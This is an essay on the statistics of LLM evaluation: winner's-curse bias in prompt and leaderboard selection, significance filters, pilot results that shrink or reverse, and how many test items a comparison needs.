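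The bias is smaller when one option is better than the others, because it needs less luck to win. With three options of equal true value, the winner's measured value is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. If their true values are one standard error apart, the bias falls to 0.54 standard errors, and the best option wins 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original paper's figure of 0.22, which came from a simulation error, to 0.54. Three prompts whose true gains are 2 points apart are only about a third of a standard error apart on 50 items. The winner's measured gain is about 5 points too high on average, and the best prompt wins less than half the time. On 500 items, the same prompts are one standard error apart, and the bias is about 1.1 points.

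These figures assume independent errors, but a team usually runs all its candidates on the same items and compares them with a single run of the incumbent. Differences in item difficulty cancel in each comparison, but random error in the incumbent's score affects every measured gain. Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that this shared error gives any two gains a correlation of 1/2, even when the systems' scores are independent and equally noisy.

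If r is the correlation between the gains, the winner's curse becomes

bias = SE × √(1 − r) × e(K)

The shared part of the error raises or lowers every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. With r = 1/2, the bias for four candidates on 50 items falls from 6.5 to 4.6 points. If the candidates are light revisions of one another and tend to fix and break the same items, r might be 0.8, and the bias would fall to 2.9 points.

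| Equally good candidates | 50 items, independent errors | 50 items, shared incumbent | 500 items, shared incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 points | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 11.8 points | 8.4 points | 2.6 points |

The columns for a shared incumbent show averages over all pilots, including those in which no candidate beats the incumbent. If four candidates and the incumbent are equally good, the incumbent comes first only one time in five, so a team that promotes the best candidate whenever it scores higher will replace the incumbent 80% of the time. The measured gain in those cases averages 6.5 points even though the true gain is zero, because a promotion is more likely when the incumbent had an unlucky run.

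Picking the candidate with the highest score is still sensible if the team has to pick one. Suppose four candidates' true gains have the 3-point spread used earlier and their errors are independent. On average, the winner of a 50-item pilot will have a measured gain of about 7.2 points and a true gain of about 1.3. Picking at random would give an average true gain of zero, while picking the winner of a 500-item comparison would give about 2.6. If its assumptions hold, the shrinkage formula reduces 7.2 to 1.3 without an extra correction for the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment for the same reason.

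The winner's curse also affects automatic prompt search. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that on MMLU-Pro, the best prompt's score on the items used to choose it averaged about 1 to 3 points above their reference value.

### The top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard picks the best of many systems on one set of items, so its top score should be too high for the same reason. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias on 14 benchmarks. They drew random samples of each benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Their correction is the average excess over 5,000 samples, adjusted for sample size. They made each sample smaller than the benchmark (268 draws for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified) so that small gaps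 between models, which may be luck, have less influence on which model wins.

The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. The smallest correction was on WildBench, which has 988 tasks. The two largest, 3.07 and 3.86 points, were on the only two sets with 50 tasks. These were the airline part of the customer-service benchmark Tau2-Bench and the instruction-following part of LiveBench.

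On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 systems tied for first place at 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Xu and colleagues also grouped systems whose plausible ranks overlapped, and the leading group had 13 members, or up to 29 with stricter intervals. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, then scored the winner on the other half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark, and the winner's score fell by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The correction reduced the average discrepancy to 0.73 points.

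The drop was much larger in sets the size of a typical pilot. Each half of LiveBench's instruction-following set has 25 tasks, and the winner among 81 models on one half scored 7.8 points lower on the other. On SWE-bench Verified, with 250 tasks in each half, the winner scored 2.0 points lower. The correction was also less reliable on the small sets. It subtracted only 4.6 points on LiveBench, where the actual drop was 7.8, and 5.9 points on the airline tasks, where the actual drop was 4.4.

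In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models with independent results and a true difference of 0.5 points each answered 500 tasks. The winner's score was about 1.2 points too high, and the worse model won 43% of the time. The formula for the winner's curse also gives a bias of about 1.2 points (0.56 × 2.2) for two equally good models with a standard error of 2.2 points each. When the true difference between the simulated models was 10 points, the bias was less than 0.01.

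In a simulation modelled on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, a version of shrinkage removed only 22% of the winner's bias, compared with about 85% for the resampling method. Shrinkage probably did poorly because it pulled scores towards the average of all 173 systems. Their abilities differ so widely that this barely changes a 500-task score, while the winner's luck is mostly relative to a few close rivals. Shrinkage is more useful for a team's prompt revisions, whose true gains probably differ much less.

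### Selection that nobody reports

Correcting for the winner's curse requires knowing how many candidates were tested. Yang and Chen cite a case in which outsiders initially didn't know the number. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that compares models head to head, then released the best one and kept the other 26 scores private.

The number of hidden variants is usually unknown, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could be before luck could explain a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Twenty-seven identical variants would count as a single try. In the scenarios they consider, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones. They measure similarity by the lowest correlation between any two variants, because the average can stay high when one variant differs from many near-copies, and that variant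 gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

Agreement on individual items can be a misleading guide to this correlation. Yang and Chen trained five versions of one model and tested them on a large knowledge benchmark and a smaller mathematics benchmark. The versions' results had a typical correlation of about 0.9 across all the items, but only 0.46 in the overall score. That score gave the two benchmarks equal weight, so the smaller one supplied 91% of the noise with 9% of the items. A team that averages a 30-item suite with a 300-item suite would have a similar problem. (The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the knowledge benchmark's subjects, instead of its questions, as the random sample.)

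On the Open LLM Leaderboard, hidden selection seldom determined whether a lead counted as evidence. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases in which one provider's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even without hidden selection. The top-ranked model's lead was one of the three exceptions. If its hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, the lead would still count as evidence with up to about 17 of them, or only eight after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs, but not with 27.

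The same problem arises inside a team. If an engineer presents a 10-point gain without mentioning nine discarded versions, colleagues will judge it as the result of a single try unless they ask how many versions were tested.

### The significance filter

Some teams try to guard against luck by accepting only statistically significant gains. In a small pilot, only very large measured gains can pass this test, so the accepted gains overstate the true ones even more than they would without it.

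With ten discordant items out of 50, eight fixes and two breaks give a p-value of 0.11, while nine fixes and one break give 0.02. The candidate therefore needs at least nine fixes, a net gain of 16 points. The minimum gain varies with the number of discordant items, but on 50 items it is never below 12 points, which takes six fixes and no breaks.

If the candidate is truly 2 points better, a significant result in its favour with ten discordant items overstates the gain at least eightfold. The candidate wins at least nine of the ten about 2.3% of the time and loses at least nine about 0.5% of the time, so roughly one in six significant results favours the wrong prompt.

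Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result in the wrong direction a type S error, for sign, and an exaggerated one a type M error, for magnitude. For a true gain g, the probabilities are

P(significant) = Φ(g/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−g/SE − 1.96)

P(wrong sign, if significant) = Φ(−g/SE − 1.96) / P(significant)

The first of these is the power of the test. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant results, ignoring their sign, divided by the true gain. Applied to the running example, these definitions give:

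| True gain | Items | Chance of a significant result | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50 | 6% | 19% | 7.5 |
| 2 points | 500 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 5 points | 50 | 12% | 2% | 3.1 |
| 5 points | 500 | 71% | under 0.1% | 1.2 |
| 10 points | 50 | 35% | under 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 10 points | 500 | over 99% | under 0.1% | 1.0 |

The first row gives 6%, while the exact calculation gives about 3%, because significance is slightly easier to reach with the bell curve than with the exact count of fixes and breaks. Even with 500 items, a significant result exaggerates a 2-point gain by a factor of 2.5.

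Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a published study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. The standard error was 8.1 points. Other research had found that voters' preferences change little during a campaign, so they considered 2 points a generous estimate of the true difference. If the true difference were 2 points, a statistically significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the difference by a factor of 9.7 on average.

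The value of g has to come from outside the pilot. If a team uses the 16 points it just measured, the calculation will show that the pilot had a good chance of detecting the gain, because only a large measured gain could have passed. Past changes that were rerun on many items provide a better estimate.

A 2026 critique, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argues that these two error rates are less useful for designing and interpreting studies than Gelman and Carlin suggest. It recommends instead reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest measured effect that would be significant, or an estimate adjusted for the bias. For the pilot with ten discordant items, the critical effect size is 16 points. A team expecting gains of 2 or 3 points could tell from this figure, before running the pilot, that the test is unsuitable, without calculating error rates.

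### Why small samples are convincing

Even trained researchers misjudge how much small samples vary. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1982, first published in 1971) asked psychologists at two professional meetings about an experiment on 20 people that had given a significant result, with a z-score of 2.23 (the effect divided by its standard error). The psychologists estimated the probability that another 10 people, analyzed separately, would give a significant result by a one-sided test. Their median answer was 0.85.

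The correct probability is a little under one half. Even if the true effect is as large as the first result, a group half the size gives an average z-score of 2.23/√2, or 1.58, which is below the 1.64 needed for significance. If the first result got attention because it was significant, it is probably exaggerated, and the chance is lower still.

For prompt changes with the 3-point spread used earlier, a second significant gain is much less likely. After a 16-point gain on 50 items, the expected true gain is 2.9 points, and a second pilot of the same size has only about an 8% chance of showing another significant gain.

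Tversky and Kahneman also observed that when a later result disagrees with an earlier one, researchers who trust small samples tend to look for a cause instead of considering chance. If a gain of 8 points on 50 items becomes a loss of 0.8 points on 500 new ones, a team might suspect a model update or a broken grader. Both are worth checking, but with the same 3-point spread, about a third of 8-point pilot gains would be followed by a loss on 500 new items even if nothing had changed.

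## What do recorded cases of shrinking and reversal show?

Teams rarely publish both a pilot and the larger run that followed it, but Lin's audit of long-video question answering includes both. It uses the long-video part of Video-MME, which has three multiple-choice questions about each of 300 videos. The incumbent system shows a model eight evenly spaced frames. One candidate replaces half of them with frames chosen for their relevance to the question, and another also adds a transcript of the soundtrack. A third uses a planner to choose the added text. The planner is a small language model that predicts, for each question, whether a transcript or the on-screen text would help.

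Lin used the first 200 questions as the selection set, and the later run of all 900 used the same answering model and grader. The table gives the gains in percentage points, with those for the other 700 questions calculated from Lin's scores and item counts.

| Comparison | First 200 items | Other 700 items | All 900 items (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen frames vs evenly spaced frames | +3.5 | +0.6 | +1.2 (−1.7 to +4.1) |
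| Chosen frames and transcript vs evenly spaced frames | +6.5 | +0.3 | +1.7 (−1.6 to +4.8) |
| Planner vs evenly spaced frames | +3.5 | +1.9 | +2.2 (−0.7 to +5.1) |
| Planner vs always adding the transcript | −3.0 | +1.6 | +0.6 (−1.2 to +2.2) |

Three of the four gains are 1.6 to 3.8 times as large on the first 200 items as on all 900. The fourth comparison changes sign, and Lin writes that the first 200 items alone would have led to the opposite conclusion about the planner. The last column understates the shrinkage because the 900 items include the first 200. The gain from choosing frames is 3.5 points on the first 200 items but only 0.6 on the other 700.

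The change of sign doesn't establish that the planner is better than always adding the transcript. The interval for its lead on all 900 items includes zero, and its lead on the other 700 has a p-value of 0.17. The larger run does remove the reason for thinking the planner is worse.

To check whether the first 200 items were unusual, Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 from the 900 and recalculated the gain from choosing frames in each. The gain was between −4.0 and +6.5 points in 95% of the draws, so the original +3.5 was not unusual. Only 2.8% of the draws gave a significant result. Lin reports that 35.8% reversed the sign of the 900-item gain, but this figure evidently counts ties as reversals. On the 900 items, choosing frames fixed 94 failures and turned 83 successes into failures, so about 30% of the draws should show a loss and another 6% or 7% a tie.

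Lin also repeated the frame comparison with a second answering model. The candidate gained 4.5 points on the first 200 items but lost 0.7 on all 900, which means it lost 2.1 on the other 700. The difference between the two subsets is about two standard errors, so chance could still explain it. But the first 200 items favoured the candidate with both models, either because Lin had tuned it on them or because they happened to suit it. A team that confirms a pilot by running a second model on the same items would not detect either problem.

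### Gains with another cause

The audit also includes a clearly significant pilot result. When the answering model saw only one frame, choosing that frame raised accuracy by 10.0 points on the first 200 items (p = 0.009). The gain was 2.7 points on all 900 items, with an interval from −0.7 to +6.0, and about 0.6 points on the other 700.

Lin had tried five numbers of frames, and this was the largest of the five gains, so the winner's curse probably contributed. The gain would still have passed a standard correction for multiple comparisons, since multiplying its p-value by five gives 0.045, which is below 0.05. The incumbent was also weak because it used the first frame of the video, which is often a title or a black screen. Using the middle frame instead raised the incumbent's score by 5.1 points, which put it 2.4 points ahead of the candidate, although that lead could be chance.

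Another comparison gave a misleading result despite using 900 items. With the second answering model, adding a transcript to the chosen frames appeared to raise accuracy by 3.2 points (p = 0.007). Lin then found that the version with the transcript had picked its frames from 198 possibilities and the version without it from 132, because someone had installed a missing software component between the two runs. When both versions picked from 132, the difference was −0.2 points.

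The clearest change of sign in the audit came from a software fault. Lin had tested the same system on two sets of 200 short clips, one of violent scenes and one of crime footage, and reported that the version with transcripts beat evenly spaced frames by 4.0 and 3.5 points. Pooling these results with those from the first 200 long-video items gave a gain of 4.7 points (p = 0.0017). But the short clips had no transcripts, so the software added none, and it gave no warning.

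With real transcripts, the gains of 4.0 and 3.5 points became losses of 6.0 and 9.5, and the pooled gain became a loss of 3.0. Compared with the same system without text, adding the transcripts lowered the score by 10.0 points on the violent scenes and 13.0 on the crime footage, and the intervals for both changes are well below zero. The crime footage was silent, but 160 of its 200 transcripts contained false phrases from the speech recogniser, such as "thank you for watching". On the violent scenes, putting the transcript before the question instead of after it removed the loss.

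Checking for discordant items, meaning those where the two versions gave different results, would have exposed the fault, because the versions with and without transcripts had given the same result on all 400 clips. Testing more items would only have measured the wrong comparison more precisely.

### An untrained model compared with itself

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that train a language model on its own answers. Researchers often judge such methods by counting the problems a model starts or stops solving after training. To see how much of this change could be measurement error, Xu, Yan and colleagues ran the same evaluation on a copy of the model, Qwen3-8B, that had not been trained on its own answers.

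The untrained model was evaluated twice on 200 problems from MATH-500, with one answer per problem at temperature 0. It solved 9 problems only in the first evaluation and 6 only in the second. There had been no training, but a reader could mistake these changes for evidence that training destroys 1.5 abilities for each one it creates.

Most of the changes came from how the server groups requests. When Xu, Yan and colleagues repeated the test with 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 results changed between evaluations, compared with 4 when they sent the requests one at a time.

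A larger benchmark doesn't remove this error. On 1,163 problems that the model solves roughly half the time, the untrained model gained 100 and lost 120. These changes are all prediction noise, so Xu, Yan and colleagues collected 128 answers per problem and counted a change only if the solve rate clearly crossed 50%. On the original 200 problems, that rule left one loss and no gains. One of the earlier "losses" had a solve rate of 89.8% both times, and one of the "gains" had fallen from 13.3% to 2.3%.

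In the same study, the ranking of two training methods reversed between the pilot and the full run. STaR trains a model on those of its answers that match the known solution, while the other method trains it on answers that agree with its own majority vote. In the pilot on 112 problems, 24 problems switched between solved and unsolved under each method. Losses made up 10 of the 24 changes for STaR (42%) and 13 of the 24 for majority voting (54%). In the full run on 1,163 problems, losses made up 106 of 255 changes for STaR (42%) and 88 of 233 for majority voting (38%).

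Majority voting looked worse in the pilot and slightly better in the full run, but neither difference is significant. Detecting a difference as large as the pilot's takes about 249 changes per method, roughly the number in the full run, so a true difference of that size would probably have shown up there.

### Training the same way three times

Xu, Yan and colleagues then repeated the training twice with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They scored all the resulting models on the same 175 problems. STaR raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Majority voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

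The 1,163-problem run had measured one trained model precisely, but a single model is weak evidence of what the same method will produce next time. To promote one trained model to deployment, a team needs to know only how good that model is. But if it wants to adopt the training method for future models, each training run is in effect a single observation, however many problems the team uses to score it.

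The same pattern appeared on AIME, which many papers use to report gains in reasoning. One year's set has 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. For a model that answers each problem once and gets about half right, the standard error of the score is about 9 points. Xu, Yan and colleagues tested majority-vote training on 60 problems from 2025 and 2026, with 128 answers to each, and accuracy changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points across three seeds.

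A paper reporting only the first of these runs would have shown a gain. Evaluation noise can't explain the spread, because the untrained model's average score stayed between 17.5% and 18.0% in eleven evaluations, so the training runs produced models of different ability on these problems. Training on answers from a much stronger model raised accuracy by 13.0, 14.7 and 15.8 points in three runs, any one of which would have given a roughly correct estimate of that method's effect.

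### A safety drop that didn't last

In a test of only 10 harmful requests, STaR training appeared to lower the model's refusal rate by 10 points. Xu, Yan and colleagues then wrote a set of 50 requests, sampled four answers to each, and ran this test three times on the same trained model. The refusal rate changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points.

For the model trained by majority vote, the three runs gave −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, even though the trained model and the requests were the same each time. The interval for the second run was −19.6 to −3.4, so that run alone would have looked like a significant safety finding.

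This result was no longer significant when repeated, but that doesn't show that training had no effect on safety. Even a test with 50 requests can reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so Xu, Yan and colleagues conclude that any change is probably smaller than that. They don't claim that the training is safe. A real drop of 5 points would fit these results, and it would matter to many teams.

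The gain from majority-vote training shrank similarly on a 200-question knowledge test, from 10.6 points in the first run to 2.0 and then 1.5. The untrained model's score ranged from 55.0% to 64.5% across the same runs, so one unlucky run of that model could account for most of the first gain.

### When a pilot finds nothing

Small samples can also make a real effect or error rate look like zero. Xu, Yan and colleagues tested whether training lets a model solve problems it previously could not. They took AIME problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and counted those it later solved at least twice in 128. To check for false alarms, they first applied this rule to two evaluations of the untrained model. None of the 25 eligible problems passed, so the rule seemed to produce no false alarms.

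A later analysis compared all eleven evaluations of the untrained model with one another, in 110 ordered pairs. The false-alarm rate was 5.8% on average and 13.6% in the worst pair. The result for one model trained by majority vote, 1 problem out of 21 (4.8%), had looked like a small real effect compared with a false-alarm rate of zero, but it was slightly below the untrained model's average.

The first check was not strong evidence of a zero rate, because 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Four evaluations of the untrained model would also have been too few, since the estimated false-alarm rate could range from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four were used. It took at least nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 2 percentage points of the final figure.

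*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a pilot with a related flaw. Its plan required all four annotation labels to appear among 102 judgments. In the later main study, one label occurred in only 0.7% of judgments. At that rate, the expected number of judgments with that label in the pilot was 0.72, and there was a 49% chance of seeing none, even if the annotators did everything right.

In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), the pilot estimate was too small rather than too large. The study measures whether an automatic grader's mistakes tend to occur together within a group of answers that a model generates for the same problem. For one category of problems with large numerical answers, the estimated correlation was 0.0 after 29 groups and 0.660 after 243. A team that stopped at 29 would have treated the grader's errors as independent and made its error bars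 too narrow. The study now reports a category only once it has at least 100 groups.

With very few measurements, differences between models can also be mostly noise. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes that AI agents write for themselves, compared five models partly by how often they copied material early on. The rates spanned 33 percentage points on three topics but only 6 on 44 topics, which left almost no basis for ranking the models. Another measure moved by as much as 68 points for one model when the control had more than the original three runs. Yet none of the study's pass-or-fail verdicts about its interventions changed, so a very poor estimate doesn't always lead to a wrong decision.

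### Results that held up

These cases don't show how often pilot results reverse in general, because authors have more reason to write about a pilot that misled them than about one that the larger run confirmed. The cases also overlap. For example, Lin's four comparisons share the same items and some of the same systems, so one unusual set of 200 questions could affect all of them.

Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, tested six models on random subsets of a music benchmark, with ten subsets at each size from 15 to 1,500 questions. Scores varied less as the subsets grew, but the average accuracy stayed about the same because nobody had picked out the best results.

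One study reports that 300 questions are enough to detect a 6-point difference between models, and that 15 are enough to detect a 30-point difference. But its test combines results from all ten subsets, so it uses up to ten times as many answers as the stated sizes suggest. A team that runs 300 questions once therefore can't count on detecting a 6-point difference.

Some of Lin's larger gains were more stable. Putting the transcript before the question, with evenly spaced frames, raised accuracy by 4.4 points across all 900 items, with an interval from 1.8 to 7.2. With the second answering model, the gain was 7.2 points. Lin tried this placement only after seeing other results, but the 4.4-point gain remains significant after correcting for the four placement comparisons.

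With the chosen frames, the same placement gained 3.5 points on the first 200 items, 4.8 on the next 250 and 1.3 on the last 450. None of these gains is significant by itself. If Lin had tested each part separately and required significance, the change would have failed all three tests, even though every part showed a gain.

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) reports a much larger effect that held up in a test on new items. Shepard gave a model an outdated text with a one-sentence correction and measured how often the model used the correction. The test had 228 items, all of which the model got wrong without the correction. When the correction named the question it answered, the model used it on more than 90% of the items, compared with about 10% when the correction gave only a labelled value.

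The difference was 83.3 points, and 77.5 on new items built from different texts. That drop of almost 6 points is larger than most of the gains in Lin's audit, but it makes no practical difference to an effect this large.

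## How many items does a comparison need?

Once a team decides the smallest gain it wants to detect, it can calculate how many items a comparison needs before running it. The calculation depends on power, the probability that the test will show a statistically significant gain, usually at the 5% level, when the true gain is that size. Teams usually aim for 80% power, which means accepting that the test will miss one in five real gains of that size.

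### From a standard error to a number of items

Let σ be the standard deviation of the per-item difference, √(d − g²), where d is the discordance rate and g is the true gain. The standard error of the measured gain is σ/√N, and a gain is significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes the measured gain below that line half the time, so the power is only 50%. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The smallest true gain that the comparison detects with 80% power is therefore

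g = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √N

This is the minimum detectable effect. Solving for N gives the number of items needed to detect a gain of size g:

N = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / g )²

With 20% discordant items, σ is about 0.45, and the minimum detectable effects are:

| Items | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 50 | 18 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 300 | 7 points |
| 500 | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

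When 20% of the items are discordant, the largest possible gain is 20 points, which would require the candidate to fix items and never break any. A gain of 18 points means about 19 fixes for every break. So a 50-item pilot can reliably detect only a candidate that is better on nearly every item where the two systems differ. (This table leaves out the g² term, which matters only in the first row or two. On 50 items, the exact coin-toss test still detects an 18-point gain a little over 80% of the time.)

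The second formula gives the number of items for a gain the team has chosen in advance:

| True gain | Discordant items | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |
| 5 points | 20% | 620 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 5% | 970 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many items. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more items. If the items come in clusters, the team also has to multiply N by the design effect. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, which is too few to reliably detect a 5-point gain at 20% discordance. At the per-item costs that Hugging Face lists for a 50-item version of the benchmark, 620 such tasks would cost between about $50 and $20,000 for each system.

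Similar systems need fewer items, as the last row shows. With 5% discordance there is much less noise, so a 2-point gain takes a quarter as many items to detect as it does at 20%. But low discordance also limits the gain, here to 5 points at most. A 50-item pilot is still too small, because two or three discordant items are too few for a significant result.

Kotawala analysed two pairs of models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard that had similar gaps, at 1.73 and 1.88 points, but needed very different numbers of questions because their discordance differed. The models in one pair gave different results on 3% of the 12,032 questions, and detecting their gap takes 778 questions. The models in the other pair differed on 26%, and detecting their gap takes 5,787.

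Kotawala also checked the formula against real results, using three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points. For each pair, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the calculated size and ran McNemar's test on each. The test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples. With a fifth fewer items per sample, it detected the gap in only about 70%.

### Published gaps that are too small for their benchmarks

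The same formula can be applied to existing rankings. Kotawala calls a comparison between two models unresolved if the benchmark has fewer items than the formula requires for a gap as large as the measured one. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between five small models were unresolved, even though each benchmark had more than 1,000 items. Gaps of up to 2 points were unresolved in all seven cases, gaps between 2 and 5 points in four of ten, and larger gaps in none of 23.

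On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved, meaning that their gaps were smaller than 2.8 standard errors. The models in an unresolved pair may still differ, and their gap can even be significant, since significance takes only 1.96 standard errors. One of the four has a p-value of about 0.007. But if the true gap is as small as the measured one, a comparison on a fresh set of 12,032 questions would have less than an 80% chance of detecting it.

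The number of unresolved pairs rises to six of nine when Kotawala treats the 14 subjects as clusters. The fourth- and fifth-ranked models are 6.6 points apart, and the ordinary formula requires only 433 questions to detect a gap of that size. This is the pair with the design effect of 31.5, so the clustered formula requires 13,621. Fourteen clusters is a small number, but resampling the subjects almost always left five or six pairs unresolved. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine unresolved.

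The clustered count suits a team that wants the result to carry over to other subjects. For a team that cares only about these 14 subjects, four of nine is the better figure.

### Pairing, and a factor-of-two mistake

Across the 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard, a formula for systems tested on separate sets of items would have required more items than the paired one, by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.3 to 5.4, and it is close to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' item scores. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes paired data.)

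This relation suggests multiplying the answer from an ordinary unpaired calculator by 1 − ρ, which works only if the calculator includes the noise of both systems. For two systems with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the paired formula requires 1,028 items. An unpaired calculation that includes both systems' noise requires 1,471 items per system, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 1,030, which is nearly the same. A calculation that includes only one system's noise gives 736, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 515. A comparison with 515 items has about 50% power instead of 80%.

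Kotawala names Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and the pwr package for R as common tools that return 736. But according to its documentation, the two-group function in pwr includes both systems' noise and should return 1,471, so the mistake may be easier to make with a one-group function. A team can avoid the mistake by calculating σ directly from the item-by-item differences.

### Lowering the noise instead of adding items

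The minimum detectable effect also shrinks if σ does, for example when a team averages repeated answers. Miller works through a comparison on 198 questions, with a data variance of 1/9 and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points. With ten answers per question, it falls to 7.5. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models, which actually implies 1/12. The two figures would then be 12.9 and 6.8.)

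Asking new questions would again help more than repeating the same ones. If each model's 1,980 answers had all been to different questions, the minimum detectable effect would have fallen to 4.2 points.

Repeating each task helps more when the systems are very similar. For two training runs that started from the same saved model, Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task on SWE-bench Verified would reduce the smallest detectable effect to about a quarter of its size, though this would take 18,000 attempts per model.

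On multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, an evaluator can remove the prediction noise without extra sampling by scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct option. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute. In a true-or-false example by Miller, setting the temperature to 0 eliminates the prediction variance but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays at 1/4, and sampling more answers to each question can no longer reduce it.

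### What a pilot can plan

The formula needs σ and g, and a pilot estimates σ much better than g. The invented pilot found 10 discordant items out of 50. The 95% interval for the true discordant rate, which is used to estimate σ, runs from about 11% to 33%, so detecting a 5-point gain would take between 340 and 1,030 items. That range is wide, but a team can plan for it. The pilot's interval for g, −4 to +20 points, gives anything from about 30 items to infinitely many.

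The difference arises because N is proportional to the discordance rate and inversely proportional to the square of the gain. When the measured gain is close to zero, a single item can change N by a large factor. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, one model won 121 of the 241 discordant items and the other won 120, and the formula gave an N of 2.4 million items. If the first model had won one of the second model's items instead, N would have been about 270,000.

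When a pilot is chosen for its high score, its measured gain is probably too large, so a run sized to detect that gain will probably be too small. A team that plans on the invented pilot's 8-point gain would run about 240 items. But if the true gains of such changes have the 3-point spread assumed earlier, the expected true gain is only about 1.5 points. The run then has about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant gain, instead of the 80% chance the team planned for.

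Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that one configuration of a coding tool led another by 5.4 points on five tasks, mostly because of a 30-point lead on one task. When Jarmak ran each configuration three more times, the lead fell to 0.35 points, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.74, and the difference on that one task was exactly zero. If the true gain were 0.35 points, a run sized to detect a 5.4-point gain would have had about 1/240 of the items it needed.

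Jarmak recommends planning around the smallest gain that would change the decision. That figure comes from the team's costs and needs, so the team can write it down before it sees any results. If a new prompt doubles the running cost, perhaps nothing under 5 points would justify it. If the candidate costs the same and is just as easy to maintain, 1 or 2 points might be worth having, but detecting them will take thousands of items. (A team that only needs to show that a candidate does no harm has a different calculation to make.)

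The pilot then provides an estimate of σ. Jarmak advises adding a margin to this estimate because a small pilot can understate σ. If the items are clustered, the pilot should include whole clusters, as Miller recommends, because otherwise the team can't estimate how strongly the items within them are related. A pilot also gives a usable estimate of the cost and running time per item, and it exposes crashes and grading faults before the team pays for the full run.

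Calculating power afterwards from the measured gain adds little because, as Jarmak points out, it largely restates the p-value. If the budget can't cover the number of items the formula requires, the team can report the minimum detectable effect for the number it can run. Readers who see "no significant difference" on 300 items then also know that the run would often have missed a true difference of less than 7 points.

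### Can 100 well-chosen items replace thousands?

The formula assumes random items, and a carefully chosen subset can do better. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU to 100. They took the results of about 300 LLMs on every question and fitted an item response theory model, which comes from educational testing and describes each question by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then sorted similar questions into 100 groups, kept the most typical question from each, and weighted it by the size of its group. To score a new LLM, they combined its weighted results on the 100 questions with predictions of how it would do on the rest.

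The estimated scores differed from the full-benchmark scores by about 2 points on average, and by more than 4 points for only one of 99 models, a very weak one. For a model with 70% accuracy, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 330 questions. The method also worked on models newer than the ones used to choose the questions. But these models were all from early 2024 or before, and Polo and colleagues warn that rapid progress could make the predictions worse. They recommend updating the questions regularly.

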